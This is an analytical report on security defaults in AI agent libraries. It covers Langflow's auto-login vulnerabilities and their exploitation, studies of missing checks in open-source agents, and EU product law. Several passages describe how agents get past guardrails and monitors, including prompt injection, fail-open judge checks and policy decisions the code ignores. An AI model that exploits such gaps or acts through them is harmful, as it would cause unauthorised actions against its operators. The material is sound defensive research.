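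Langflow's maintainers knew that automatic login was unsafe outside development. The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers* (2026) quotes the source code of version 1.12.8, which describes automatic login as a setting that "bypasses authentication and should only be used in development environments". It was on by default in that version. In *API keys and authentication*, written for version 1.9, Langflow told developers to turn it off and never to expose the server directly to the internet without proper protection, but this advice, like LlamaIndex's notes on SQL permissions, helped only the people who read it.

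Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-28597* (2026) describes a flaw in Langflow versions before 1.5.1 that appeared only when developers followed the advice to turn off automatic login. Langflow then failed to check who owned a flow, so any signed-in user could open another user's flows. The maintainers may have missed this because fewer people used the safer setting, which is another drawback of not making it the default.

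### Sixteen months of partial fixes

The maintainers began tightening the login in June 2025 with Langflow's *feat(auth): update AUTO_LOGIN authentication to enforce API key or JWT requirement* (2025). (A JWT is a signed token that proves a user has logged in.) Version 1.5 required other programs to use an API key when sending requests to Langflow, but it also added a second setting, on by default, that skipped this requirement. The maintainers explained that users would not need to change their existing workflows, and they planned to remove the second setting in version 1.6.

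According to Langflow's release notes, version 1.10 removed a default superuser password. Developers who turned off automatic login without setting their own password were therefore no longer left with the default one. Automatic login remained on by default.

IBM, which handles vulnerability reports for Langflow, then published two bulletins about the default. *Unauthenticated Superuser Token Issuance via Auto-Login Endpoint* describes CVE-2026-9103, in which the server gave anyone who asked a superuser token that lasted 365 days. IBM (2026) reported on July 2 that an attacker could take over a server with default settings by combining automatic login with a function that runs submitted code. This flaw, CVE-2026-9198, has a severity score of 9.8. IBM named version 1.10.1 as the fix for both.

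The earlier changes shortened the life of the tokens, but Langflow still issued them to anonymous visitors, as Trent (2026) explains in *MCP as the New Attack Surface*. On October 28, IBM published a bulletin on four more flaws in all versions from 1.0.0 to 1.12.8. IBM described one as "an incomplete remediation of an auto-login security control". Trent identifies this flaw as CVE-2026-93680, which also scores 9.8.

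Langflow turned automatic login off by default in version 1.13.0, released on October 22, 2026. The change covers the official Python packages, the tagged source archives and the Docker images, and Langflow lists it as a breaking change. A company that followed IBM's advice on July 2 and upgraded to 1.10.1 probably believed that the upgrade had solved the problem, but unless it had also changed the setting, it kept the unsafe default for another 16 weeks.

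Only version 1.13.0 includes the fix, and IBM offers no workaround for companies that can't upgrade yet. Version 1.12.8, released the same day, doesn't include it. The maintainers sometimes add security fixes to older versions, as the release notes for Langflow 1.11.5 (August 2026) show. They may have hesitated here because a new login requirement can lock out everyone who never set a password, which users wouldn't expect from a small update.

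### Which attacks used the login default

The US agency CISA keeps a catalog of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. It contained six Langflow flaws on October 30, 2026, by The Hacker News' count. Only some depended on automatic login.

The clearest case is CVE-2026-9198, the combination that IBM reported in July. MITRE's *CVE-2026-9198* shows that CISA rated its exploitation as active on July 17, fifteen days after IBM's bulletin, and added it to the catalog on August 4. *Active exploitation of Critical Vulnerability in IBM Langflow OSS*, a notice from Singapore's Cyber Security Agency, also reports attacks and says that the flaw affects default deployments.

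Other attacks exploited flaws that a password requirement would not have fixed. In CVE-2025-3248, a function that runs submitted code never checked for a login, according to Intruder's *CVE-2025-3248* (2025). Trent reports that ransomware groups exploited this flaw. CVE-2026-33017 was a similar mistake in a function meant to be public. Particle.news' *CISA Adds Actively Exploited Langflow RCE to KEV, Sets April 8 Deadline* reports that attackers exploited it within about 20 hours of the advisory and stole files containing keys.

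CVE-2025-34291 came mainly from loose rules about which websites may send requests to a Langflow server. CSA Singapore's *Critical Vulnerability in Langflow* (2026) confirmed on May 29 that attackers were exploiting this flaw. Particle.news' *CISA Adds Langflow and Trend Micro Apex One to KEV* (2026) mentions reports linking attacks on Langflow to the Iranian group MuddyWater.

Attackers also tried to exploit CVE-2026-33497, a flaw that exposed server files to anyone who requested them. One of those files holds the key Langflow uses to sign login tokens, so an attacker who obtained it could forge a login even where the company required passwords. CrowdSec counted 275 internet addresses sending such requests between August 19 and 31 (*CVE-2026-33497*, 2026). Shortly afterwards, Arghire reported attacks through another code-execution flaw, CVE-2026-0768 (*Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow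 Vulnerability*, 2026).

| Flaw | Caused by the login default? | Evidence of attacks |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-3248 | No | In CISA's catalog since May 5, 2025 |
| CVE-2026-33017 | No | In CISA's catalog, with a deadline of April 8, 2026 for US agencies to fix it |
| CVE-2025-34291 | No | In CISA's catalog since May 22, 2026 |
| CVE-2026-9198 | Yes, together with a function that runs code | In CISA's catalog since August 4, 2026 |
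| CVE-2026-33497 | No | Attempts seen by CrowdSec from August 19, 2026 |
| CVE-2026-0768 | No | Reported by Arghire on September 1, 2026 |
| CVE-2026-93680 | Yes | No confirmed attacks by early November 2026 |

The last row may change. Metasploit, a widely used collection of tools for testing and attacking systems, already includes a module for CVE-2026-93680. The module connects to a server without a password and lists the server's tools, but doesn't run any code.

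The default also made other flaws more dangerous. IBM's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Langflow OSS PythonREPLComponent via Builtins Injection* describes a component that was supposed to restrict what Python code could do but left Python's built-in functions available. Automatic login let attackers exploit this without an account. A safe default would have required one, which would have limited the danger even before anyone discovered the flaw.

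### How quickly a corrected default spreads

If orchestration libraries serve as safety infrastructure, most applications should get a corrected default when they next upgrade, but that may not happen for a long time. LangChain 0.1.11, an early 2024 version still widely downloaded in late 2026, requires a 0.1 version of LangChain Core, and LangChain released no fix for the 0.1 line. People and automated systems were therefore still installing the vulnerable code in large numbers nearly a year after the advisory.

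The download figures are monthly and recent, so they show that the old version is in use, but not how many applications run it or how many of those save and restore outside data. Lifetime downloads are even less informative because they include test installations deleted years ago.

Developers often pin a package, which means limiting which versions they install so that an update can't break their program. They can pin one exact version or accept only small updates, such as any version that starts with 0.3. This choice determines whether they get a new default.

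| Versions the developer accepts | LangChain Core's new defaults | Langflow's new default |
|---|---|---|
| One exact older version | Never arrive | Never arrives |
| Small updates within the 0.3 line (LangChain Core) or 1.12 line (Langflow) | Arrive at the next installation | Never arrives |
| Always the newest version | Arrive at the next installation | Arrives at the next installation |

The difference in the second row comes from LangChain changing its defaults in patch releases for both lines. A new default also can't override an explicit setting. If the retailer's configuration file contains `LANGFLOW_AUTO_LOGIN=true`, perhaps copied from an old tutorial, just upgrading the package won't turn automatic login off. Trent therefore advises companies to upgrade and then confirm that the setting is off.

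Upgrading Langflow also takes more work than replacing one package. Companies that used automatic login have to set up an account with a password before upgrading, or they may be unable to sign in. Deleting and reinstalling the program to regain access can permanently delete their flows. Version 1.13 also removes two components for storing data, Chroma and Local DB, and moves local storage to a different database. A company that uses these components has to replace them before it can safely rely on the new version, even if it only wants the login fix. Langflow recommends testing new versions in a separate installation first, which is good advice but adds delay.

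Attackers needed about 20 hours to exploit CVE-2026-33017, and a careful company might take longer than that to read the upgrade instructions. Attackers also keep returning to old flaws. Langflow fixed CVE-2025-34291 in December 2025, and CISA confirmed attacks the following May. The attempts CrowdSec counted in August 2026 targeted a flaw fixed in version 1.7.1, when the latest version was already 1.11.5. In November 2026, posts collected by Intruder described someone using CVE-2025-3248, by then 19 months old, against a decoy server run by the security company VulnCheck.

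This suggests that attackers still expect to find outdated servers, but it is weak evidence of how many remain. Scanning the internet takes so little effort that it can be worthwhile even if only a handful of servers are vulnerable. CrowdSec's 275 addresses belong to the senders of the requests, not the victims, and a decoy records an attempted attack without showing that it would work on other servers.

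There seem to be no public figures on how many Langflow servers have moved to version 1.13 or how many still log everyone in automatically. A monthly scan of public servers, recording each server's version and whether it requires a password, would give a good estimate. The scan would miss servers inside company networks, where automatic login is less dangerous but still gives every employee, and any intruder, full control.

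The corrected default helps people who install the newest Langflow for the first time, because they have to choose a password before they can build anything. Upgrading isn't enough for companies that ran an open server before the change. Someone may already have copied the keys for their model provider or databases, and those keys keep working after the upgrade. Cornelißen (2026), in *Langflow*, advises these companies to treat all keys stored on the server as stolen and replace them.

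## What developers install and implement

Anyone can look up a library's defaults, but there is little information about the applications built on it, just as there are few figures on Langflow servers. Package counts give a rough idea of how many developers a default could affect. The best evidence of which checks developers add comes from surveys and the code of popular open-source agents.

### How many projects use each library

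Wang and colleagues collected 1,575 agent projects from GitHub, each with more than ten stars (users' public bookmarks) and some activity between 2022 and July 2025. For each of ten frameworks, they recorded how many stars it had, how many repositories depended on it, and how many of the 1,575 projects used it. The table shows seven of the ten.

| Framework | Stars | Dependent repositories | Projects in the sample |
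|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain | 119,000 | 272,000 | 105 |
| LangGraph | 20,600 | 33,400 | 26 |
| LlamaIndex | 45,100 | 23,000 | 12 |
| CrewAI | 40,000 | 17,200 | 19 |
| AutoGen | 51,400 | 3,900 | 22 |
| Semantic Kernel | 26,600 | Not available | 2 |
| MetaGPT | 59,200 | 119 | 2 |

LangChain has almost 12 times as many dependents as LlamaIndex, so by this measure its defaults matter most. Yet only 105 of the 1,575 projects, about 7%, used it, and the counts for all ten frameworks add up to 199. The true numbers are probably higher, because the researchers relied partly on topic tags that developers add to their own projects. Even so, many agent projects may not use a well-known framework, and no library's defaults would affect those projects.

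In the top quarter of projects by stars, 96% combined two or more frameworks. This is hard to reconcile with the other counts. The top quarter has about 394 projects, so 96% of them would account for at least 756 framework uses, far more than the 199 counted. The figures are consistent only if the 96% includes libraries outside the ten or describes a smaller group of projects.

Developers could plausibly combine libraries, because LangChain and LlamaIndex do different jobs. One library's defaults may then not determine all of an application's checks. If the furniture retailer runs its refund agent on LangChain and searches its sales database with LlamaIndex, it gets two sets of defaults. LangChain's middleware can inspect the question that goes into the LlamaIndex tool and the answer that comes out, but not the SQL query in between.

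Datadog's *State of AI Engineering* covers software that companies are running, not GitHub projects. Datadog sells monitoring software and can see which packages its customers' services depend on. The share of organisations using an agent framework rose from just over 9% in early 2025 to almost 18% a year later. The organisations counted may include some that build nothing with language models, so the figure doesn't mean that 82% of LLM applications lack a framework. Datadog also acknowledges that its customers use cloud services more than other companies do.

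The same data suggest that experiments on older models are still relevant. In March 2026, nearly two years after its release, GPT-4o was the most common model in the requests Datadog examined.

### Stars, dependents and downloads

pepy.tech counted 170 million downloads of LangChain over 30 days in autumn 2026. pepy.tech's *nemoguardrails* gives 479,164 for NeMo Guardrails over 30 days, ending in late November or early December. Two undated pages give monthly figures for other packages. PyPI Stats' *Best Alternatives to llama-index* lists about 5.5 million for LlamaIndex's core package, and PyPI Stats' *llamafirewall* lists 6,256 for LlamaFirewall, a guardrail toolkit from Meta. Because the dates differ, only the large differences mean much.

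LangChain has about 355 times as many downloads as NeMo Guardrails. Even `langchain-experimental`, the package for risky code, had about five times as many downloads in mid-2026 as NeMo Guardrails had in late 2026. These ratios don't measure how many LangChain applications have guardrails, because LangChain's own middleware comes with the main package, many companies use a commercial detection service, and a limit inside the refund function needs no package.

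| Measure | What it counts | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Stars | People who bookmarked the project | Whether they ever ran it |
| Dependents | Repositories on GitHub that list the package | Private company code, or whether a project is still in use |
| Downloads | Each time a computer fetches the package | How many people or applications use it |

Stars can be a misleading measure of how widely a library is used. MetaGPT has more stars than AutoGen but only 119 dependents, and Wang and colleagues suggest that it serves mainly as a demonstration.

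Automated builds inflate download counts, which for LangChain reached 5.2 million in a single day. *Analyzing PyPI package downloads*, a guide for Python developers, explains how to count only downloads made through pip, the standard installer. In its example, the testing tool pytest had 2.1 million downloads in 30 days, 1.8 million of them through pip. This filter removes copies made by other software but not automated builds, which also use pip. Download counts can also understate use, since a company may download a package once and distribute it internally.

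None of these measures records which features a developer uses. An application that uses LangChain only to split documents into passages counts as much as an agent that pays refunds. Version numbers are slightly more informative. For example, the widely downloaded LangChain versions 0.3.27 and 0.1.11 predate version 1.0, so they lack its middleware.

### Controls in 157 popular agents

In *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026) examined 157 open-source agents with at least 100 stars. Each agent let a model take actions such as running commands, editing files or controlling a browser. Reviewers read the code, settings, documentation and tests, and recorded what each agent could do and which controls they could find.

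In 152 of the projects, a model could get similar capabilities through several routes, such as a command line, a browser and a plugin. Of these, 142 (93.4%) had some form of approval or authorization, 106 (69.7%) had sandboxing, and 101 (66.4%) had rules about which actions were allowed.

Those rates are high, given that most orchestration libraries leave such controls off by default. This is some evidence against a strong version of the hypothesis, because many of these developers evidently added protection on their own. But nearly half of the projects are coding tools, where running commands is an obvious danger, and the sample includes OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, which have engineering teams that the furniture retailer lacks.

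The figure for approval also covers more than people approving risky actions, because Dai and colleagues count any explicit grant of permission. One of their examples is Cherry Studio, a desktop assistant that requires a secret token before other programs can use parts of its local server. The token is useful, but it wouldn't stop a misled agent that already has access.

A project can also have a control on one route to an action but not on another. In 123 projects, the reviewers found a possible way for an action that needs permission in the interactive version to run without it in another mode, such as an automatic mode or a direct request from another program. Of these, 114 had an approval or authorization control somewhere. The retailer could make the same mistake by requiring an employee's approval in its support chat and later adding an overnight job that calls `issue_refund` directly.

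Dai and colleagues recommend designing controls around the protected action or data, so that the controls apply on every route to it. For the retailer, this means putting the limit inside `issue_refund`. They also recommend a test that fails if someone removes the control. The table shows how common each kind of test was.

| Kind of test | Projects (of 157) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary software tests | 137 (87.3%) |
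| Security or safety tests | 95 (60.5%) |
| Evaluations, benchmarks or simulated attacks | 78 (49.7%) |
| Prompt injection, jailbreaks and similar attacks | 8 (5.1%) |

Browser Use, a library for agents that control a web browser, illustrates the difference between the second and fourth rows. Its tests confirm that the agent can't open forbidden sites, even through a disguised web address. The reviewers found no test of whether a web page can take over the agent. They identified a path from untrusted text to a sensitive action in 45 projects. Of the projects that needed a prompt-injection test, 97.8% lacked one, which matches 44 of those 45.

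These numbers cover only mechanisms that reviewers could see, and they don't measure whether the mechanisms work. Reviewers could also miss protection outside the repository, such as a refund limit in a company's payment system. Dai and colleagues used automated searches and a language model to find candidates and had people check them, but didn't measure how often reviewers agreed. Small differences between the percentages therefore mean little, but the gap between 87.3% and 5.1% is much too large to explain this way.

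### Working out which checks are missing

Because a missing check leaves no code for a reviewer to find, Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, worked out what each program should check before looking at what it did check. They studied 496 places in 40 popular open-source agents where the program sends a request to a model and acts on the reply. At least five of the agents, including Codex, Gemini CLI and OpenHands, are also in Dai and colleagues' sample, so the two studies are not fully independent.

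Weng and colleagues call the set of conditions that a model call has to meet its contract. A condition can apply before the call, in the prompt or after the reply. They used four AI agents, all running GPT-5.6 Sol, to derive and compare the contracts:

1. The first agent read the code and described what the model call had to achieve, leaving out the program's existing checks.
2. The second saw only this description. It listed the ways in which the call could go wrong and proposed constraints that would prevent each failure.
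3. The third saw only the code and listed the constraints that the program already had.
4. The fourth compared the two lists.

The second agent could include a constraint only if it gave a concrete failure that would happen without that constraint. The constraint also could not reject any legitimate reply or repeat another constraint. Three of the researchers reviewed the work, making 17,428 judgments in total. Those who reviewed the expected constraints did not see the code. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.95, where 1 is perfect.

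For the refund agent, the description might state that the model chooses the next step for one customer's ticket and the program carries it out. The second agent might derive three constraints: the chosen tool is one the program offered, the order belongs to this customer, and the refund does not exceed the payment. LangChain's normal process enforces the first. If the developer adds no other checks, the call meets one third of its contract, the same as the median in the study.

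### Many checks, few complete contracts

The programs had code checks both before and after 82% of the model calls. But 63% of the expected constraints had a gap, and only 26 of 492 calls (5.3%) met their whole contract.

In most of the gaps, the program had a relevant check. The program covered 39% of the expected constraints only partly, for instance on some routes but not others, and enforced another 4% too late or too weakly. It allowed behavior that directly conflicted with 5%, and had no counterpart for 15%.

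The 5.3% figure also adds less information to the 63% figure than it may seem to, because most calls had several expected constraints and failed if they missed even one. If a call has four constraints and a 37% chance of meeting each one independently, its chance of meeting all four is 0.37⁴, or about 2%. The actual rate, 5.3%, was somewhat higher.

The worst gaps were in the checks run after the model replied. Programs usually checked a reply's format but often didn't check whether its content was acceptable. STORM, a program that writes encyclopedia-style articles, asks a model whether a user's topic is appropriate and tells it to answer "Yes." or "No." with a reason. The code rejects the topic only if the reply begins with "No", so an apology or a lowercase "no" counts as approval. LangChain's sample guardrail for final replies has the same weakness.

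Gemini CLI has an optional check in which a model judges whether a tool call complies with a security policy. The code allows the call if the model's reply is empty or unreadable, or if the request to the model fails. Five of the check's six possible outcomes permit the call.

Other rules appeared only as instructions in the prompt. TradingAgents, a finance program, has a prompt instructing the model to choose at most eight market indicators from a list of exact names, but its code doesn't check how many the model chose or whether their names match the list. Weng and colleagues found 268 such rules that ordinary code could have enforced.

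The programs did not protect important decisions much better than other output. Nearly half of the model outputs (48%) helped determine what the program did next or ran as code, and 73% of these went only to the program or to other models, so no person saw them before they took effect. Calls with such outputs had gaps in 61% of their expected constraints, compared with 66% for other calls.

### From gaps to working attacks

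A gap in a contract is not necessarily a vulnerability, so Weng and colleagues traced each gap by hand to see whether a bad reply from the model could cause harm, and then tested the most relevant ones.

| Stage | Gaps remaining |
|---|---|
| All gaps | 1,697 |
| Technically exploitable | 290 |
| Missing check would block or limit the attack | 114 |
| Triggered in a test | 68 |

The first step eliminated most gaps, for example because they arose before the model had replied or because a later check caught the bad value. The remaining 114 came from 60 underlying faults. The researchers triggered 38 of these faults, which accounted for 68 gaps, or 4% of the original total. That 4% is a more useful estimate of the danger than 63%, but it is probably too low. The tests used only one model, deepseek-v4-flash, with at most ten versions of each attack. For 15 of the 22 untriggered faults, the model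 or its provider's safety system refused to produce the harmful value, which a different model might produce.

Some faults occurred without an attacker. In all five runs, JARVIS, an assistant that chooses among other AI models, picked one outside its permitted candidates because the model making the choice had invented an identifier that happened to exist elsewhere. In Skyvern, a browser agent, the policy engine refused a click in every run, but the code that performed the clicks never read the decision.

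Weng and colleagues wrote a patch of 1 to 366 lines for each of the 38 faults. Every patch stopped the original attack, and 23 closed the fault completely. The remaining faults needed a judgment about meaning, a stronger sandbox or some other change that a small patch couldn't provide. Labels telling the model that some text was untrusted were less reliable, and worked in one of the two cases where there was an effect to stop.

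### What maintainers could build in

Weng and colleagues recommend several defaults to framework maintainers. Libraries should reject any tool name or argument outside the declared tools. When a parser can't read a reply, it should raise an error instead of treating the reply as ordinary text. A guardrail should return a refusal that can't be confused with a normal result. Libraries should give each model call only the tools it needs.

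Their list of recurring gaps gives a rough idea of how much these defaults could help. Four types of gap correspond most closely to the recommendations:

| Type of gap | Number |
|---|---|
| Incomplete format checks | 249 |
| Failures treated as approval or as a normal result | 146 |
| Actions the program doesn't validate | 138 |
| Access to more tools than necessary | 90 |

Together they make up 623 of the 1,697 gaps, or 37%. Better defaults could therefore fix a substantial minority of the gaps, though probably fewer than 37%, because fixing some of these also requires knowledge of the application. Most of the other gaps require it too, for example to check whether the program has the right input or whether a summary is accurate.

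The recommendations are also an inference from the study, which did not test them. Weng and colleagues excluded frameworks from their sample and did not compare agents built on different libraries. Some of the 40 agents use their own loop, which a better default in LangChain would not change.

### What developers say they use

Surveys can include companies whose code is private. In May and June 2026, the investment firm Amplify Partners worked with the software companies Notion and Vercel, which also publishes an agent framework, to survey people who build with AI. Notion reports 1,053 responses, while *The 2026 State of AI Engineering* (Yaron, 2026) reports 1,048. The table shows some of the controls respondents said they used to manage agents.

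| Control | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Human approval | 73% |
| Limits on tools or access | 60% |
| Sandboxes | 40% |
| Automated tests before an action | 32% |
| Mostly prompting alone | 3% |

Approval and sandboxing were both less common than in the projects Dai and colleagues studied. This may mean that popular open-source agents are better protected than most. However, the two studies defined the controls differently, and Dai and colleagues' sample included many coding agents, which have a greater need for sandboxing.

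Amplify Partners' *The 2026 AI Engineering Report* (2026) found that, among teams using agents, the share that let the agents write data rose from 52% to 89% in a year. Only 15% of respondents listed safety or policy violations among the things they monitored most closely, while 48% listed cost. Only 15% tested their systems with simulated attacks.

It is unclear which agents the respondents had in mind. The question about permissions included the answer "We don't use agents internally", so some people were probably describing coding assistants they used at work. A developer who approves each change a coding assistant makes would count towards the 73%, even if their customer-service agent issued refunds without approval. The survey also had no question about whether a control came from a library's default. About 68% of respondents worked in organisations with fewer than 100 people, and 23%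 were founders or chief technology officers.

LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering* reports on a slightly larger survey, with 1,340 responses from late 2025. Customer service was the most common main use for agents, at 26.5%. About 89% of respondents had tools for observing their agents, and 52.4% tested the agents on prepared examples. The published results don't include a question about guardrails. LangChain sells a product for observing and testing agents, which may explain the choice of topics.

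Human approval is also common in finished products. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 agent systems in use in April 2026, including Claude Code, Cursor and Devin. Fifteen asked for approval while the agent was working, 16 let users limit what the agent could access, and 14 let users write rules for it. But one coding task can trigger dozens of approval requests, and people who see that many tend to stop reading them. An employee of the retailer who has to approve every $5 refund may soon approve a $5,000 one without noticing, which the retailer could avoid by requiring approval only for large refunds.

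### A study of one changed default

The main gap in this evidence is that it does not isolate the effect of a library. Both code studies looked at popular agents instead of ordinary business applications, and Weng and colleagues also left out plain chatbots and document search. Comparing LangChain applications with Semantic Kernel applications would not isolate the effect either, because developers choose their library. A bank that picks Semantic Kernel might also have stricter security rules, and those rules could explain its extra checks.

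When a library changes a default, researchers can make a fairer comparison by following the same applications before and after the change. CrewAI's switch to a read-only default for its SQL tool in April 2026 is a good candidate, and LlamaIndex's SQL engine, which had no such change, could serve as the comparison. Researchers could find public applications that used either tool in March 2026 by searching for the relevant code, without requiring a minimum number of stars, and exclude tutorials and abandoned projects as far as possible.

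They could then run the March and October versions of each application with a test database and try to make the model's query delete a row. This would show whether the protection worked, and the code would show why. If the deletion succeeded, the application might still use an old version of CrewAI that lacks the new default, or its developer might have overridden the default by setting `allow_dml=True`.

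The results might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Applications that block the deletion | March 2026 | October 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrewAI | 20% | 65% | +45 points |
| LlamaIndex | 20% | 25% | +5 points |

The change for LlamaIndex is an estimate of what would have happened anyway, for example because coding assistants had improved. Subtracting it from the change for CrewAI leaves an estimated effect of 40 percentage points. This assumes that both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Researchers could check that assumption by comparing the groups' trends over the previous year.

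To help rule out other explanations, the researchers could also try to read another customer's orders, which a read-only default does not prevent. If CrewAI applications improved just as much on that test, the developers had probably become more careful in general, and less of the improvement would be due to the default.

The comparison should keep all the applications from March, including those that never upgraded. Developers who upgrade quickly may be more careful than others, so counting only them would exaggerate the effect. In the same week, CrewAI removed its tool for running code, which may have led some developers to review their security or leave CrewAI.

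Public repositories would still be a poor substitute for the retailer's private code. A monitoring company such as Datadog could help by reporting which versions of a framework its customers run, without naming them. That would show how quickly a new default reaches production, though not whether developers had turned it off.

The study would also cover only one kind of default. Few people who ask questions about sales data need to delete rows, so most developers have little reason to undo CrewAI's change. A prompt-injection detector would need a separate study, because its false alarms would give developers a much stronger reason to switch it off.

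## Whether law and public policy should act on library design

In the cases so far, maintainers decided for themselves whether to change a default. Governments could require safe defaults, and the European Union will do so for commercial software from December 2027. But most orchestration libraries are free, and EU law places much lighter requirements on free software.

### What "secure by default" means in EU law

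The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers software and hardware supplied commercially in the EU that can connect to a device or network. These products must have a "secure by default configuration" and go on the market with no known exploitable vulnerabilities. They must also prevent unauthorised access and limit the ways an attacker could get in.

The act doesn't list which settings count as secure. The manufacturer must assess the risks of the product's intended purpose and of any other use it can reasonably foresee, then apply the relevant requirements. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of official guidance from July 2026, explains that the manufacturer can't base this assessment on cost or its own tolerance for risk.

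Under the act, giving every visitor administrator rights, as Langflow did until October 2026, would be very hard to defend in a product meant for public servers. LangChain's empty middleware list is a less obvious case. A manufacturer could argue that an agent without tools does little damage and that the developer chooses the tools. A regulator could reply that developers will foreseeably build agents that issue refunds, so the library should at least make them decide whether refunds need approval. The act covers only cybersecurity, so it wouldn't require a filter for insults or bad medical advice.

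The act also regulates documentation. A manufacturer's instructions must describe foreseeable misuse that could create significant security risks, and must give companies that build the product into their own the information they need to comply. The maker of a paid library might therefore have to state prominently that nothing checks the values passed to tools. The act is weaker on sample code. In draft guidance from March 2026, the European Commission wrote that code in tutorials does not count as placed on the market, although developers often copy it into their products.

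Manufacturers can release unfinished software that doesn't comply, but only for a limited testing period and with a clear notice, and they should assess its risks first. LangChain kept its experimental package available for nearly three years before archiving it, and a company selling a similar package could hardly call that a testing period.

Tightening a default should not cause legal trouble, because the act treats a change that only reduces security risk as an ordinary update that needs no new assessment. The act also requires manufacturers to release security updates separately from new features where technically feasible. Langflow 1.13 combined its login fix with the removal of two components, and a manufacturer that did the same would have to explain why it couldn't release the fix on its own.

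### What has applied since September 2026

So far, manufacturers' main duty under the act is reporting. Since September 11, 2026, a manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability in its product has had to send an early warning within 24 hours, more details within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. According to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026), ENISA opened its reporting platform on the day the duty began.

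This duty also covers products that were already on the market. The secure-by-default rule, which starts on December 11, 2027, covers products that were on the market before then only if their manufacturers substantially modify them afterwards. A paid library that went on sale in 2026 could keep an unsafe default for years if it received only minor updates. But new features that add to the security risk can count as a substantial modification, and agent libraries often get new features, so few would stay exempt for long.

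### Manufacturers and stewards

The act distinguishes manufacturers from open-source software stewards. A manufacturer supplies software under its own name as part of a commercial activity, even if users pay nothing. A steward is an organisation that provides lasting support for free software intended for commercial use, without placing that software on the market itself. The act places no duties on individuals who publish free software without making money from it, or on people who contribute code to projects they don't control.

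| | Manufacturer | Steward |
|---|---|---|
| Secure defaults | Required from December 2027 | Not required |
| Security updates | Usually for at least five years | No fixed period |
| Reporting exploited vulnerabilities | Since September 2026 | From December 2027, if involved in development |
| Written security policy | Part of wider duties | Required from December 2027 |
| Maximum fine | €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | None |

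The figures for fines come from *Cyber Resilience Act*, a guide by the Italian software company noze. The later reporting date for stewards follows from the act's timetable, in which the article on manufacturers' reporting takes effect early but the article on stewards does not.

A steward's policy must encourage secure development, and a steward must cooperate with the authorities on request. If LangChain is a steward, an authority could therefore ask how it handles vulnerabilities, but could not fine it for an empty middleware list. According to OpenSSF's *Stewards Playbook*, stewards also can't use the CE mark, which shows that a product complies with EU rules. The mark therefore won't help developers choose among free libraries.

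### A free library with a paid service

LangChain gives its library away and sells a product for observing and testing agents. Whether it is a manufacturer or a steward of the library depends on whether the free software counts as a way of making money. The Commission's draft guidance includes several similar cases:

| What the publisher does | How the draft classifies the free software |
|---|---|
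| Sells optional training and support separately | Not on the market |
| Sells a paid edition of the same software | Not on the market, but the company is the free edition's steward |
| Gives away a privacy app through which users can buy access to extra servers | On the market, so the publisher is a manufacturer |
| Gives away a JavaScript library and uses it in its own paid product | Not on the market, but the company is its steward |

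A library whose users can send records of their agents' work to the publisher's paid service resembles both of the last two cases. The publisher looks more like a steward if the library works fully without the service and the publisher sells the service on its own website. It looks more like a manufacturer if the library itself leads users to a purchase or needs the service for an important feature.

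On this reasoning, LangChain is probably the steward of its main library, because developers can build and run agents without the paid product. But the act's introduction gives "a software platform through which the manufacturer monetises other services" as an example of commercial supply. A regulator could argue that a free library with millions of downloads is such a platform.

With Semantic Kernel, Microsoft resembles the company in another of the draft's examples, which sells an operating system and publishes free libraries for its users. The Commission treats that company as a steward of the libraries. The comparison would fail if a regulator saw Semantic Kernel mainly as a way to sell Microsoft's cloud services.

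The final guidance doesn't remove this uncertainty. According to Orrick, it confirms that free software can count as being on the market if it is used to monetise other products, but that an option to buy support separately is not enough to put it there. The guidance isn't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative answer.

Under the final guidance, software that users only access remotely is not a product, as Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* explains. The hosted service would still come under the act if the library counted as a product and needed the service to perform one of its functions. Otherwise, the main EU security law for the service is NIS2, a directive that covers medium-sized and larger cloud providers.

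### What the retailer has to do

Under the act, the furniture retailer's responsibility for its refund agent depends on how customers reach the agent. If they use a chat window on the retailer's website, the agent is remote software and falls outside the act. If the retailer publishes a phone app that needs the agent for one of its functions, the app is a product and the agent on the server is part of it. The retailer would then be a manufacturer.

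As a manufacturer, the retailer would have to take reasonable care in choosing components, including free ones. Under the act, this could mean checking whether a component has a CE mark, gets regular security updates or appears in vulnerability databases, or running additional security tests. If the retailer found a flaw in LangChain, it would have to report the flaw to the maintainers, fix it in its own product and share any fix it wrote.

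Most of these checks would miss an unsafe default. LangChain could have frequent updates and no open CVEs, and its agent would still issue refunds without approval. Only the additional tests might reveal the problem. The retailer would still be responsible for the whole product, so it couldn't excuse the missing approval step by blaming LangChain's default.

The distinction between website and app makes sense for a law about products, but it has little to do with the danger, because a prompt injection could cause the same unauthorised refund through either.

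### The Product Liability Directive and the AI Act

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which takes effect on December 9, 2026, covers some of the software that the Cyber Resilience Act leaves out. It makes manufacturers liable for damage caused by an unsafe product even if they were not at fault, and treats hosted software as a product. A missing security update can also make a manufacturer liable. But the directive compensates individuals for injury, damaged property and lost data, so the retailer couldn't use it to recover fraudulent refunds.

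The directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. If a company builds such a library into a commercial product and a flaw in the library injures someone, the victim can claim against the company but not against the volunteers who wrote it. A library with a paid service attached again raises the question of what counts as commercial.

In a footnote to its draft guidance, the Commission notes that the directive does not treat "the mere source code of software" as a product. The Commission adds that the supplier could still be liable under national law. Python developers usually receive a library as source code and run it directly, so the same files are both source code and working software. A court might have to decide whether such a library counts as a product.

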